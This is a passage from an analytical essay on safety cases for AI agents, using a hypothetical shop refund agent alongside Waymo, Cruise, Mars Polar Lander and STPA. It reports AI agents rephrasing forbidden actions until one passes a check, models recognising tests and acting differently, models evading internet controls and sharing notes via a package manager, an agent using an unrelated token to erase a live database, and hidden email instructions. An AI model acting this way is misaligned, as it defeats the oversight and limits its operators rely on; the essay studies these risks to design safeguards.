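The method records the possibility of a missing hazard as a doubt. The keypad case relies on the rule that if engineers have dealt with all the identified design errors, the design is safe in this respect. Goodenough and colleagues challenge this rule with an undercutting defeater, the doubt that some design errors may not have been identified. The shop owner could raise the same doubt about A1. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software in which such a doubt would leave the top claim unsupported until someone refuted the doubt or accepted it as a residual risk.

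Their own example is an electric light. The case that it works covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring. One defeater is that covering these parts is not enough, because the light might work now and fail soon afterwards. After investigating this objection, they add future failures to the case, which they could do only because someone had thought of it.

A count of doubts includes only the doubts people have identified. A careless team that thinks of two doubts and removes both reaches 2|2, or "total confidence" in this scheme, while a careful team might be at 18|20. Goodenough and colleagues say that the total matters less than the doubts that remain, but the careless team has no identified doubts remaining. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, and they stop when no further doubt seems credible. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*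 (2024) points out that the theory also has no rule for how much confidence should rise when a team removes a doubt.

### A stricter standard

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is more demanding. When an author splits a claim, a "side-claim", much like the side-warrants in CAE, must make the step logically valid. For a split over hazards, the side-claim must state that the author has identified all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evidence of a diligent hazard analysis, using a well-accepted method, might be enough to support this. Such evidence shows that the team searched properly, but it supports completeness only if proper searches usually find every hazard, which is hard to establish for a new kind of system.

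The case as a whole must also be indefeasible. A belief is indefeasible if no new information would undermine the reason for holding it. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes this idea from the philosophy of knowledge and illustrates it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but learning that the clock had stopped would undermine that reason.

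Only someone who knew everything could be sure of meeting that standard, so Rushby settles for a case in which we cannot imagine any such information. Rushby raises the objection that nobody can know they have thought of all the "unknown unknowns", and replies in part that the standard is valuable because it is so demanding, since authors have to argue that they have thought of everything. This is a good reason to adopt the standard, but authors can meet it and still miss a hazard. The designers of the Thule station might have met it honestly, because they hadn't thought of the moon.

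Assurance 2.0 also lets safety case authors accept small remaining doubts. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that can tolerate two faults but might have a third. A safety case author can estimate how likely and how serious a third fault would be and record the decision to accept that doubt, but only because someone has already thought of it.

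Doubt about whether the hazard list is complete can limit confidence in a whole safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a case that an AI system would not give dangerous help to cyberattackers. Being 95% confident in that part required being 99.3% confident in each of its seven components, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one component were a claim that the hazard list is complete, and reviewers were only 90% confident in it, their confidence in the whole could not exceed 90%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Several separate arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

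### Whether anyone wants to find them

All these methods depend on people searching hard for reasons their own system might be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to do this, because developers have blind spots. Developers also benefit from finding their system safe. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. Greenblatt thinks this effect is worse if the company would release the model anyway, because the safety case then serves mainly to make the company look good. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports with the strongest evidence on both sides.

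Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry similarly found that the aircraft's safety case had missed obvious risks, and it listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the document's faults. The inquiry recommended renaming such documents "Risk Cases", but a new name may not change much. A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that calling the document a risk report would make the people writing it more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

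Greenblatt also considers the objection that risk reports let developers off too lightly. If evidence is scarce, a safety case should fail, which suggests stopping, whereas a risk report may find no compelling evidence of danger, which suggests going ahead. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers but expects that in practice they would just write bad safety cases. Writing a safety case can also help people find hazards. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who credits thinking about safety cases with drawing attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. In one of Clymer's examples, an argument turns one copy of a model against people, and that copy repeats the argument to the other copies.

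Greenblatt's *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) raises a further objection, which would apply even if the hazard list were complete. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts, Greenblatt puts their chance of making a high-assurance safety case below 20%. Such a case would show, for example, that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%.

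The two main obstacles are well-known hazards. One is theft of the model by the most capable states, which Greenblatt doubts any company could prevent in that time. The other is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. Greenblatt thinks even unusually favourable evidence might only reduce the probability of scheming to about 3%, so the company would still need other safeguards to cut the risk by a factor of about 13. Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop if they fail, because a pause of several years would destroy their competitive position. Greenblatt also thinks the more responsible companies often shouldn't pause, since they could use their AI to reduce the risks from the others.

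These estimates are one researcher's judgement, and they concern far greater dangers than a shop's losses. The shop owner needs to rule out a £50,000 loss and can partly do so without knowing what might cause it.

### Limits that hold whatever the cause

A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than one that a core with enough material would be very unlikely to reach the wrong configuration. The first argument doesn't require a list of the ways a core might melt. They also recommend using a few outside measurements, such as a reactor's temperature, pressure and flow, to define a safe region. A simple protection system, or guard, would then keep the plant inside that region. The guard can respond to a rise in temperature even if nobody knows the cause.

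Suppose the shop owner replaces the original three hazards with six more specific ones and considers two safeguards. The first is a content filter that checks messages for signs of fraud, hidden instructions and forbidden promises. The second is a £1,000 daily cap on total refunds, which the payment company enforces and the agent cannot change. The seventh row of the table stands for a hazard the owner has not thought of.

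| Hazard | Content filter | Daily refund cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong order | No help | Limits the loss |
| 2. A customer sends a false complaint | Catches some | Limits the loss |
| 3. An email contains hidden instructions to pay refunds | Catches some | Limits the loss |
| 4. The agent puts the wrong price on a product page | No help | No help |
| 5. A script damages the order database | No help | No help |
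| 6. The agent promises customers free replacements | Catches some | No help |
| 7. *Not on the list:* the agent refunds customers who haven't complained | No help | Limits the loss |

The seventh hazard arises because the owner has told the agent to keep complaints down. The agent learns that people rarely complain after a refund, so it starts refunding everyone whose parcel is a day late. Each refund is below £200 and goes to a real customer with a polite and accurate message, so they all pass the filter.

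If the agent makes 60 of these refunds a day, averaging £70 each, it pays out £4,200 a day. The owner checks the refund account every 14 days and stops the agent on seeing the total. The losses by then are:

$$\text{filter only: } 14 \times 4{,}200 = £58{,}800 \qquad\qquad \text{with the cap: at most } 14 \times 1{,}000 = £14{,}000$$

The cap keeps the loss below the £16,000 that the safety case allows for refunds. The owner could train the filter to detect unrequested refunds, but only after learning that they are a hazard.

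The £14,000 limit still depends on the owner noticing the problem at the first check. Without that check, the cap would allow £365,000 of refunds in a year. Keeping the annual total below £16,000 without the owner's help would require a cap of about £43 a day, which is less than one average refund.

The cap also covers only refunds. An agent that reaches the cap and is still trying to prevent complaints might send discount vouchers instead. The owner therefore also needs a list of the ways value can leave the shop, such as payments, vouchers, stock and binding promises. This list is easier to complete than a list of causes, because the owner sets the agent's permissions. But the owner could still overlook a permission or fail to realise what the agent can do with it.

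Some harms are also hard to cap. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, the owner can't get them back, and there is no running total to watch as there is with refunds. Limiting how many customer records the agent may open in a day would bound the number of people affected, but not the harm to each of them.

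## Environments too varied to test, and what driverless cars show

The refund cap holds whatever customers write to the shop, but most of the owner's other evidence depends on what they write. An audit of past refunds or a batch of test emails supports the safety case only under the environment assumption, which is that next year's messages will resemble the ones in the sample.

Driverless taxis are the best precedent for writing safety cases for AI agents in environments too varied to test. City streets also produce situations that nobody listed in advance, yet companies have written safety cases for driverless cars and have since counted the cars' crashes.

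### How a safety case covers an open road

Developers of driverless cars start by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive. The car must also detect when it is leaving that domain and respond safely, such as by pulling over. The University of York's 2022 guidance, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), includes both steps. Under SACE, a developer describes the operating context, searches it for hazardous scenarios, and argues separately that the system stays safe if it leaves that context.

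The international standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, for example when a car brakes hard in traffic because its working camera misclassifies a person on a poster as a pedestrian. Engineers who follow it classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm by testing that the car copes | Redesign the car, or restrict where it drives |
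| **Unknown** | No action needed | Search by driving and simulation, and argue that few remain |

Because nobody can count the scenarios in the bottom right cell, engineers look at how often new hazardous scenarios still turn up. This rate is informative only if they drive in the conditions the car will face.

The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. Much of it is long lists of things that developers might overlook. In the safety case, they must address each item or explain why it doesn't apply.

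The driverless taxi company Waymo uses a safety case whose top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Its engineers classify possible hazards along several dimensions, set acceptance criteria, and assess each new version of the software and hardware against them. The assessment covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company runs the service. The software can also request information from a remote worker to help interpret an unusual scene.

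### What the crash figures show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

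| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals assume the human crash rate is exact, so they account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time, so the count of three serious crashes could be too low.

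The gap is too large for the choice of baseline to explain. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test, but nobody has good records of how many miles such people drive.

These results are strong evidence that a developer can test a system well enough for an open environment, provided the environment has limits. They also show how much the measured safety advantage depends on the cities and crashes sampled. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56, which are 90% and 71% lower. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes,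 so a city with a different mix of crashes would produce a different average.

None of the five cities gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The crash totals pool many versions of the software, so Waymo relies on the safety case rather than the totals to judge whether its next release is safe enough. It uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

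### A crash inside the operating conditions

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour before it stopped again. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, citing safety and the company's account of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

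The crash happened well within Cruise's operational design domain, on a city street where the company had permission to operate. An operational design domain specifies where and when a car may drive, but not most of what can happen there. Engineers could have foreseen each part of the crash, though the combination was rare.

Pulling over was also supposed to be the safe response when something went wrong. But it was safe only if the car had an accurate picture of its surroundings, and that picture is least reliable in a crash.

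The shop agent has an advantage here, because stopping is usually harmless. If it leaves a strange email for the owner, a customer waits a day. But the agent has to recognize that the email is strange, and an email outside the tested conditions has no sign as obvious as falling snow is for a driverless car.

### How many clean trials are enough

At the time of the accident Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. A short calculation shows how little a record of that length can establish about rare events. If each trial has the same chance p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

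$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Five million miles without a particular kind of accident therefore shows only that it happens less than about once every 1.7 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to road deaths. American road crashes killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would need to observe nearly 100 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but the company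 still considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

For the shop owner, a trial is one agent running for one year. The claim is that the chance of losing more than £50,000 is below 1 in 1,000, so the owner needs:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{0.001} = 3{,}000 \text{ agent-years}, \qquad 3{,}000 \times 240{,}000 = 720 \text{ million actions}$$

One bad year in the record would raise the requirement to about 4,700 agent-years. Testing 720 million actions at a penny each would cost £7.2 million, or 144 times the loss the owner is worried about.

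A supplier with 3,000 customers could collect the evidence in a single year, but only if the shops are alike and their failures are independent. Suppose the payment company has a 1 in 50 chance each year of changing its software in a way that makes every agent issue thousands of duplicate refunds. The fleet would then have a 98% chance of a clean year, after which the supplier would report 3,000 clean agent-years but have only one year of evidence about this kind of failure. Every shop's real risk would be at least 20 times the owner's limit.

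An acceptable average risk can also hide a much higher risk at some shops. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 shops take advance orders, which the agent handles badly, giving each of those shops a 5% chance of a large loss each year. About one year in five would pass without a large loss. The average risk across the fleet is only 1 in 2,000, which meets the limit, but an owner who takes advance orders faces 50 times the acceptable risk.

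Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the general limits of this kind of testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aviation rules had led manufacturers to aim for no more than one failure per billion hours in critical flight software. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from the development process, similar earlier products and mathematical proof, and found that none of it could justify confidence so far beyond what testing supports. Even for modest targets, the tests must present situations about as often as they arise in real use. Otherwise the formula bounds the failure rate in the tests but not in the shop.

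### What changes when the agent is software

A developer can run thousands of copies of a software agent at once, so running many trials is easier than it is with cars, but making those trials representative is harder.

Part of the difficulty is that the agent's tasks have no natural limit. A driverless taxi only has to carry people along roads, however strange the traffic, while the shop's mailbox can receive a legal threat, a spreadsheet, or a request to write a wedding speech. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that today's agents are new because they work out what to do when nobody has specified a complete model of the task for their tools and environments.

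The owner can still estimate how much of the mail is unfamiliar. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing, uses the kinds of thing that have appeared exactly once in a sample. If N is the size of the sample and N₁ is the number of kinds seen once, then:

$$P(\text{next one is a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose the owner sorts 20,000 old emails by the kind of request, and 100 kinds appear only once. About 0.5% of new emails will then be of a kind missing from the sample, or about 250 a year if the shop receives 50,000. Knowing this, the owner could arrange for a person to answer anything unfamiliar. But the estimate depends on how finely the owner sorts the emails, and it assumes that next year's customers will be like last year's.

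It also assumes that an agent treats emails of the same kind in similar ways. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers normally rely on small changes in input to cause only small changes in output. A car that brakes well at 30 miles an hour will almost certainly brake well at 31. Language models are sensitive to context, so a small change in wording can produce a very different response. A successful test on one email is therefore weaker evidence about a similar email.

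Agents run in a loop, which makes this worse. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that correctly rejects a forbidden action, then rephrases it several times until one version gets past the rule. If a check stops each attempt 99% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A test that stops after the first refusal would miss the later attempts.

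The environment also reacts to the agent. If the agent is generous to customers who mention a lawyer, someone will post about it, and more customers will mention lawyers. Other drivers adapt to driverless cars too, but they can't copy a trick from a forum and use it from home. Some customers will also use their own agents to write to the shop. If thousands of those agents use the same model, they may all find the same successful wording in the same week, which is a pattern that doesn't appear in past mail.

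Software companies also replace models often, and a year is a long time to keep one in service. Evidence from 3,000 agent-years may therefore mostly concern models the shop no longer uses.

### Tests that a model recognises

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars ran their full emissions controls only when their software detected a laboratory test. Engineers had designed the software to do this. A language model could behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because a test can contain clues that it is a test, such as invented company names or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave.

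A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* mentions that Google's Gemini model described an evaluation as a "clear AI safety sandbox" and chose the misaligned option anyway. A model might behave worse in a test because it treats the consequences as fictional. Whether it behaves better or worse, the test is an unrepresentative sample of its behaviour, because recognising the test changes what the model does.

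The dangerous case for the owner is an agent that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction q of them, only the rest are informative, and the bound becomes:

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}$$

If the agent recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean agent-years of testing support a limit of only 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves in the shop, however many are run. The owner doesn't know q, the share of tests the agent recognises, and it may rise with a more capable model.

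One remedy is to test on real mail. The agent reads each message and proposes an action, but a person answers the customer. This removes most of the clues, but it also removes the customer's reactions, because a customer who never sees the agent's reply can't argue with it or exploit it. A supplier can restore these reactions by letting the agent answer a small share of customers under a low refund cap. That gives fair evidence about refunds and limits the money lost on them, but an untested script could still destroy the database on the first day.

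### Letting a model write the tests

If people can't imagine enough situations, a language model could write more. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) divided unsafe behaviour into sixteen kinds, such as exceeding authority or drifting from the original task. Human experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each kind. GPT-5.4 then used those examples to write 100 more per kind, and a filtering process kept 60. This gave 67 scenarios of each kind and 1,072 in total.

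In one scenario, the agent helps a city office close building permits. A summary states that a building has passed every inspection, but the underlying records show the fire inspection is still pending. A simulated user, also played by GPT-5.4, urges the agent to avoid delays. The agent reads the records, reports no problem, and closes the permit.

Jia and colleagues tested agents built on twelve models, released between 2024 and 2026, in 25,728 episodes. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes. When the context was misleading, as in the permit case, the rate was above 60%. An instruction that stressed the agent's limits and the danger of its actions lowered the rate for most kinds of risk.

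This is good evidence that such failures are easy to provoke, at least in the models tested. A shop owner could use the same method to find hazards much faster than a person could by reading old mail, which would move scenarios from "unknown" to "known" in the ISO 21448 grid.

The 47.1% figure isn't the failure rate that a safety case needs. The scenarios are designed to apply pressure, and there are equally many for each kind of risk, whereas real mail is mostly routine questions, with a mix of problems that differs from shop to shop. To turn 47.1% into a yearly risk, the owner would need to know how often customers create each of these situations, and that information can come only from the shop.

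The new scenarios also stay close to the sixteen kinds and seven examples that people wrote. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, built the simulated tools, played the user and served as the main judge, so a situation it can't generate or recognise as harmful could be missed at every stage. Jia and colleagues used three other models and human reviewers to check the verdicts, which guards against errors in judging but can't add missing scenarios. Most episodes were limited to four turns, and a longer trial of 180 of the scenarios was limited to ten, while the shop agent works for months.

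### Where the agent ends

Everything so far assumes that the owner can tell the agent from its surroundings. Long (2026) questions this assumption in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety research community, describes drawing a system boundary as the first step of a safety argument. The parts the designer controls usually go inside the boundary, and the rest is the environment. The argument misses risks the designer is responsible for if the boundary is too small, and makes the designer answer for things beyond anyone's control if it is too large.

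Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, the same ones that researchers study as "agent foundations", the theory of what an agent is and how it can reason about a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* gives a reason to think the boundary between a model and its environment is one of these problems. Within a single session, the model receives and produces text, and the boundary is clear. Over a longer period, its answers affect what people do, and developers may use records of its conversations to train its successor. The next model's environment then includes effects of the last one.

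Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, uses an incident at OpenAI to raise a similar problem. During internal security tests, models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and used a package manager, a tool for distributing software, as a message board where supposedly separate runs shared their discoveries. Autio asks whether the agent was the model, one running copy with its tools, or the whole group of copies. The answer also affects the statistics, because 3,000 test runs are not 3,000 independent trials if they can leave notes for one another.

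For the shop agent, at least four boundaries are possible:

| Boundary drawn around | A hazard it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The language model | A script can move money without meeting the £200 limit |
| The model with its instructions, tools and permissions | A staff member has left the payment company's password in an order note, and the agent can read it |
| All of this, plus the shop's files, passwords and website | Customers learn which complaints bring refunds |
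| All of this, plus the customers | Few hazards, but the owner can't control the customers |

The password is a realistic danger. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. When it had a problem with its login details, it took an access token from a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. That volume held the live database.

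The agent's operational design domain was nominally the staging environment, but the agent could reach anything the token unlocked. The shop owner should therefore set the boundary by what the agent can reach rather than by the task it was assigned. That means searching the files for passwords, moving them elsewhere, and having the payment company refuse any request to raise the cap.

That deals with the second row of the table better than the third. Customers will keep learning from the agent's replies, and no password can prevent that. But the owner can leave customers outside the boundary and still account for the agent's influence on their behaviour, by checking whether complaints rise after refunds become easier to get. For this agent, Long's problem can mostly be handled by keeping careful track of what is inside the boundary and what the agent influences outside it.

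This problem becomes more serious as agents become more capable. The owner's boundary depends on a list of routes by which the agent can affect the world, and a more capable agent can find routes that aren't on the list, as the models in OpenAI's tests did with the package manager. The designer of a driverless taxi, by contrast, can be sure that the taxi will still be confined to the road if its driving improves.

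## STAMP: accidents in which no component fails

The boundary determines what the shop owner has to analyse. The owner's safety case also assumes composition, meaning that if the agent, the payment company's software and the order database are each safe, they are safe together. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the critics of Perrow mentioned earlier, developed a theory of accidents called STAMP that starts from cases where this assumption fails.

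One such accident was the loss of Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, in 1999. As Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), the lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down as soon as sensitive sensors on the legs signalled that it had touched the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for them, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, possibly because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. Its engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

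The sensors behaved as expected, the software met its requirements, and the engines stopped on command. A better requirement would have saved the spacecraft, so it is fair to blame the requirements. But testing each part against its own specification could not have revealed the fault, because the fault was in the specification.

Sometimes the parts don't belong to the same project. In Washington state, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. When the ferries docked, the cars couldn't be driven off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An agent that works with whatever services its user has will run into many combinations that nobody designed.

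Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which engineers can study parts separately and then combine the results:

- Each part operates independently of the others.
- Each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the system.
- No feedback loops or other indirect effects connect the parts.
- Engineers can examine the interactions two at a time and combine them into a total.

The weight of an aircraft meets all four conditions, so engineers can weigh the parts separately and add the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that safety in older electromechanical systems also came close enough to meeting them. Software made the conditions much harder to meet. For example, Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing defended a new subsystem of the 737 MAX to regulators by citing its good record on a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft in ways that pilots didn't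 know about, so its record on the tanker was little evidence of its safety in the 737 MAX.

### Safety as a control problem

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a property of the whole system, and accidents as the result of inadequate control over how the system behaves. Leveson and Thomas use air traffic as an example. If every airline chose its own routes and times, each choice might be sensible, but too many aircraft could still arrive at Chicago at 5 pm. Someone who can direct all the aircraft has to keep them apart.

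The basic unit of the theory is a control loop, which has these elements:

- A *controller* makes decisions. It can be a person, a program or an organisation.
- *Control actions* are the controller's commands to whatever it controls.
- *Feedback* is the information that comes back.
- The *process model* is the controller's picture of the thing it controls, which feedback keeps up to date.

An accident can start anywhere in the loop, and a wrong process model is a common cause. Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing while the spacecraft was still in the air. Aircraft software has made the opposite error, treating a landed plane as if it were still flying. Thrust reversers slow a plane after touchdown but are dangerous in flight, so software blocks them until the wheels carry weight and spin. On one very wet runway, the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning, the software kept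 blocking the reversers, and the plane ran off the end into a small hill.

STAMP still counts component failures as causes, since a broken sensor can make a process model wrong. It also adds other causes, which can change the remedy. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Adding the missing feedback was a better fix than strengthening the pedals, which would have left the cause in place.

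### STPA, step by step, for the shop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that Leveson and Thomas built on STAMP to find hazards before an accident.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. The shop owner has one, which is losing more than £50,000 in a year. Then come the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough, and it has to be something the designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten, without naming any component or cause. The owner's list might be:

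- H1: The shop pays out money that it doesn't owe.
- H2: The shop offers prices or makes promises that the owner wouldn't approve.
- H3: The order database doesn't match what customers ordered.

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the shop must pay out only money that it owes". H1 covers all its causes, including misread complaints, false complaints and refunds that nobody requested, whether or not anyone has thought of them. As before, such a broad entry gives people little idea what to look for, and the remaining steps are meant to help with that.

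**Step 2: the control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. For the shop, it would contain these links:

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sets instructions and permissions, stops the agent | Agent | Emails that the agent leaves for the owner |
| Owner | Sets the £1,000 daily cap | Payment company | Refund total, which the owner checks every 14 days |
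| Payment company | Pays or refuses a refund | Shop's account | Account balance |
| Agent | Requests a refund | Payment company | Confirmation or refusal |
| Agent | Changes a price | Product pages | The new page |
| Agent | Runs a script | Order database | The script's output |

Customers belong at the side of the diagram because they send the agent messages but have no authority over it. However, a customer can control the agent in practice by hiding instructions in an email, so the owner should also draw a control arrow from the customers.

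Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with each controller's responsibilities, then working out what facts it needs to meet them and what feedback would supply those facts. The owner is responsible for stopping the agent if it pays refunds that the shop doesn't owe. The owner therefore needs to know why the agent paid each refund, but the table has no such feedback. The payment company knows the total but not the reasons, while the agent has the reasons and no running total. The owner could discover this gap without first imagining an agent that refunds people who haven't complained.

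**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard in four ways: if the controller doesn't give it, if the controller does give it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Here are two of the shop's commands:

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
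|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests a refund | A customer who is owed money claims it through the bank, which charges the shop a fee | The shop doesn't owe the money | The agent asks again before it learns that the first request succeeded | Doesn't apply to a single payment |
| Owner stops the agent | Wrongful refunds continue | The agent is halfway through a script, so the database is left partly updated | The owner acts only at the next fortnightly check | The owner restarts the agent before fixing the cause |

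Stopping a software agent is usually harmless, and it is safe between tasks, but the second row shows that stopping in the middle of a task can cause damage.

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The analyst now asks why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect. In the case of the repeated refund, suppose the owner's instructions tell the agent to resend a request if no confirmation arrives within a minute, and the payment company promises to confirm within five minutes. Confirmations normally take seconds, but after the payment company changes its software, they take 90 seconds. The agent's records show that the refund has failed, so it sends another request, and the customer receives the money twice.

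If the shop makes three refunds of £150 a day, it now pays out £900 instead of £450. Each refund is below the £200 limit and the total is below the £1,000 cap, so an owner who looks only for totals near the cap sees nothing wrong. By the 112th day, the extra payments add up to more than £50,000. The agent followed its instructions and the payment company kept its promise, but, as with Mars Polar Lander, the two specifications don't fit together.

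The owner could ask the payment company to refuse a second refund on the same order. Leveson and Thomas would prefer this to closer monitoring. Their first choice is a design that cannot produce the hazard. Their second is a passive control, such as a governor that limits an engine's speed, which works without anyone having to detect a problem. Active controls come last because someone or something has to notice the danger and respond correctly in time. A refusal built into the payment system is close to a passive control, and the owner's fortnightly check is an active one.

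### Leveson's case against safety cases

Leveson also objects to safety cases themselves. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) noted that people used the term in many ways, and reserved it for an argument for why a system is safe. Although Hawkins works at York, where GSN began, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) groups Leveson's criticisms under three headings.

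The first is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. The second is timing. If engineers write the argument after finishing the design, it can't improve the design, and by then there is a lot of pressure to approve the system. Leveson returned to this in a 2020 white paper on GSN, which Leveson's web page *Nancy's White Papers* summarises as discussing the difficulties with "after-the-fact assurance" and the alternatives to it. The third criticism is that the work can become paperwork that produces a document nobody uses.

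Leveson's slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, also criticize safety efforts for often assuming that a system will stay the same throughout its life. This problem matters more for agents than for most machines.

The best-known example of these faults is the loss of the aircraft Nimrod XV230, which Haddon-Cave investigated. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the crash to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. It reports that Haddon-Cave found the use of safety cases to be one of the major contributors to the accident.

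The inquiry's findings can support either side, however. Hawkins quotes its verdict that the Nimrod's safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", but also its conclusion that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the case with proper skill and care. The fire also began with a fuel leak, an ordinary component failure. The Nimrod is therefore strong evidence of how badly people can write safety cases, but it only weakly supports the claim that arguing from parts to whole is the main danger.

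### The replies

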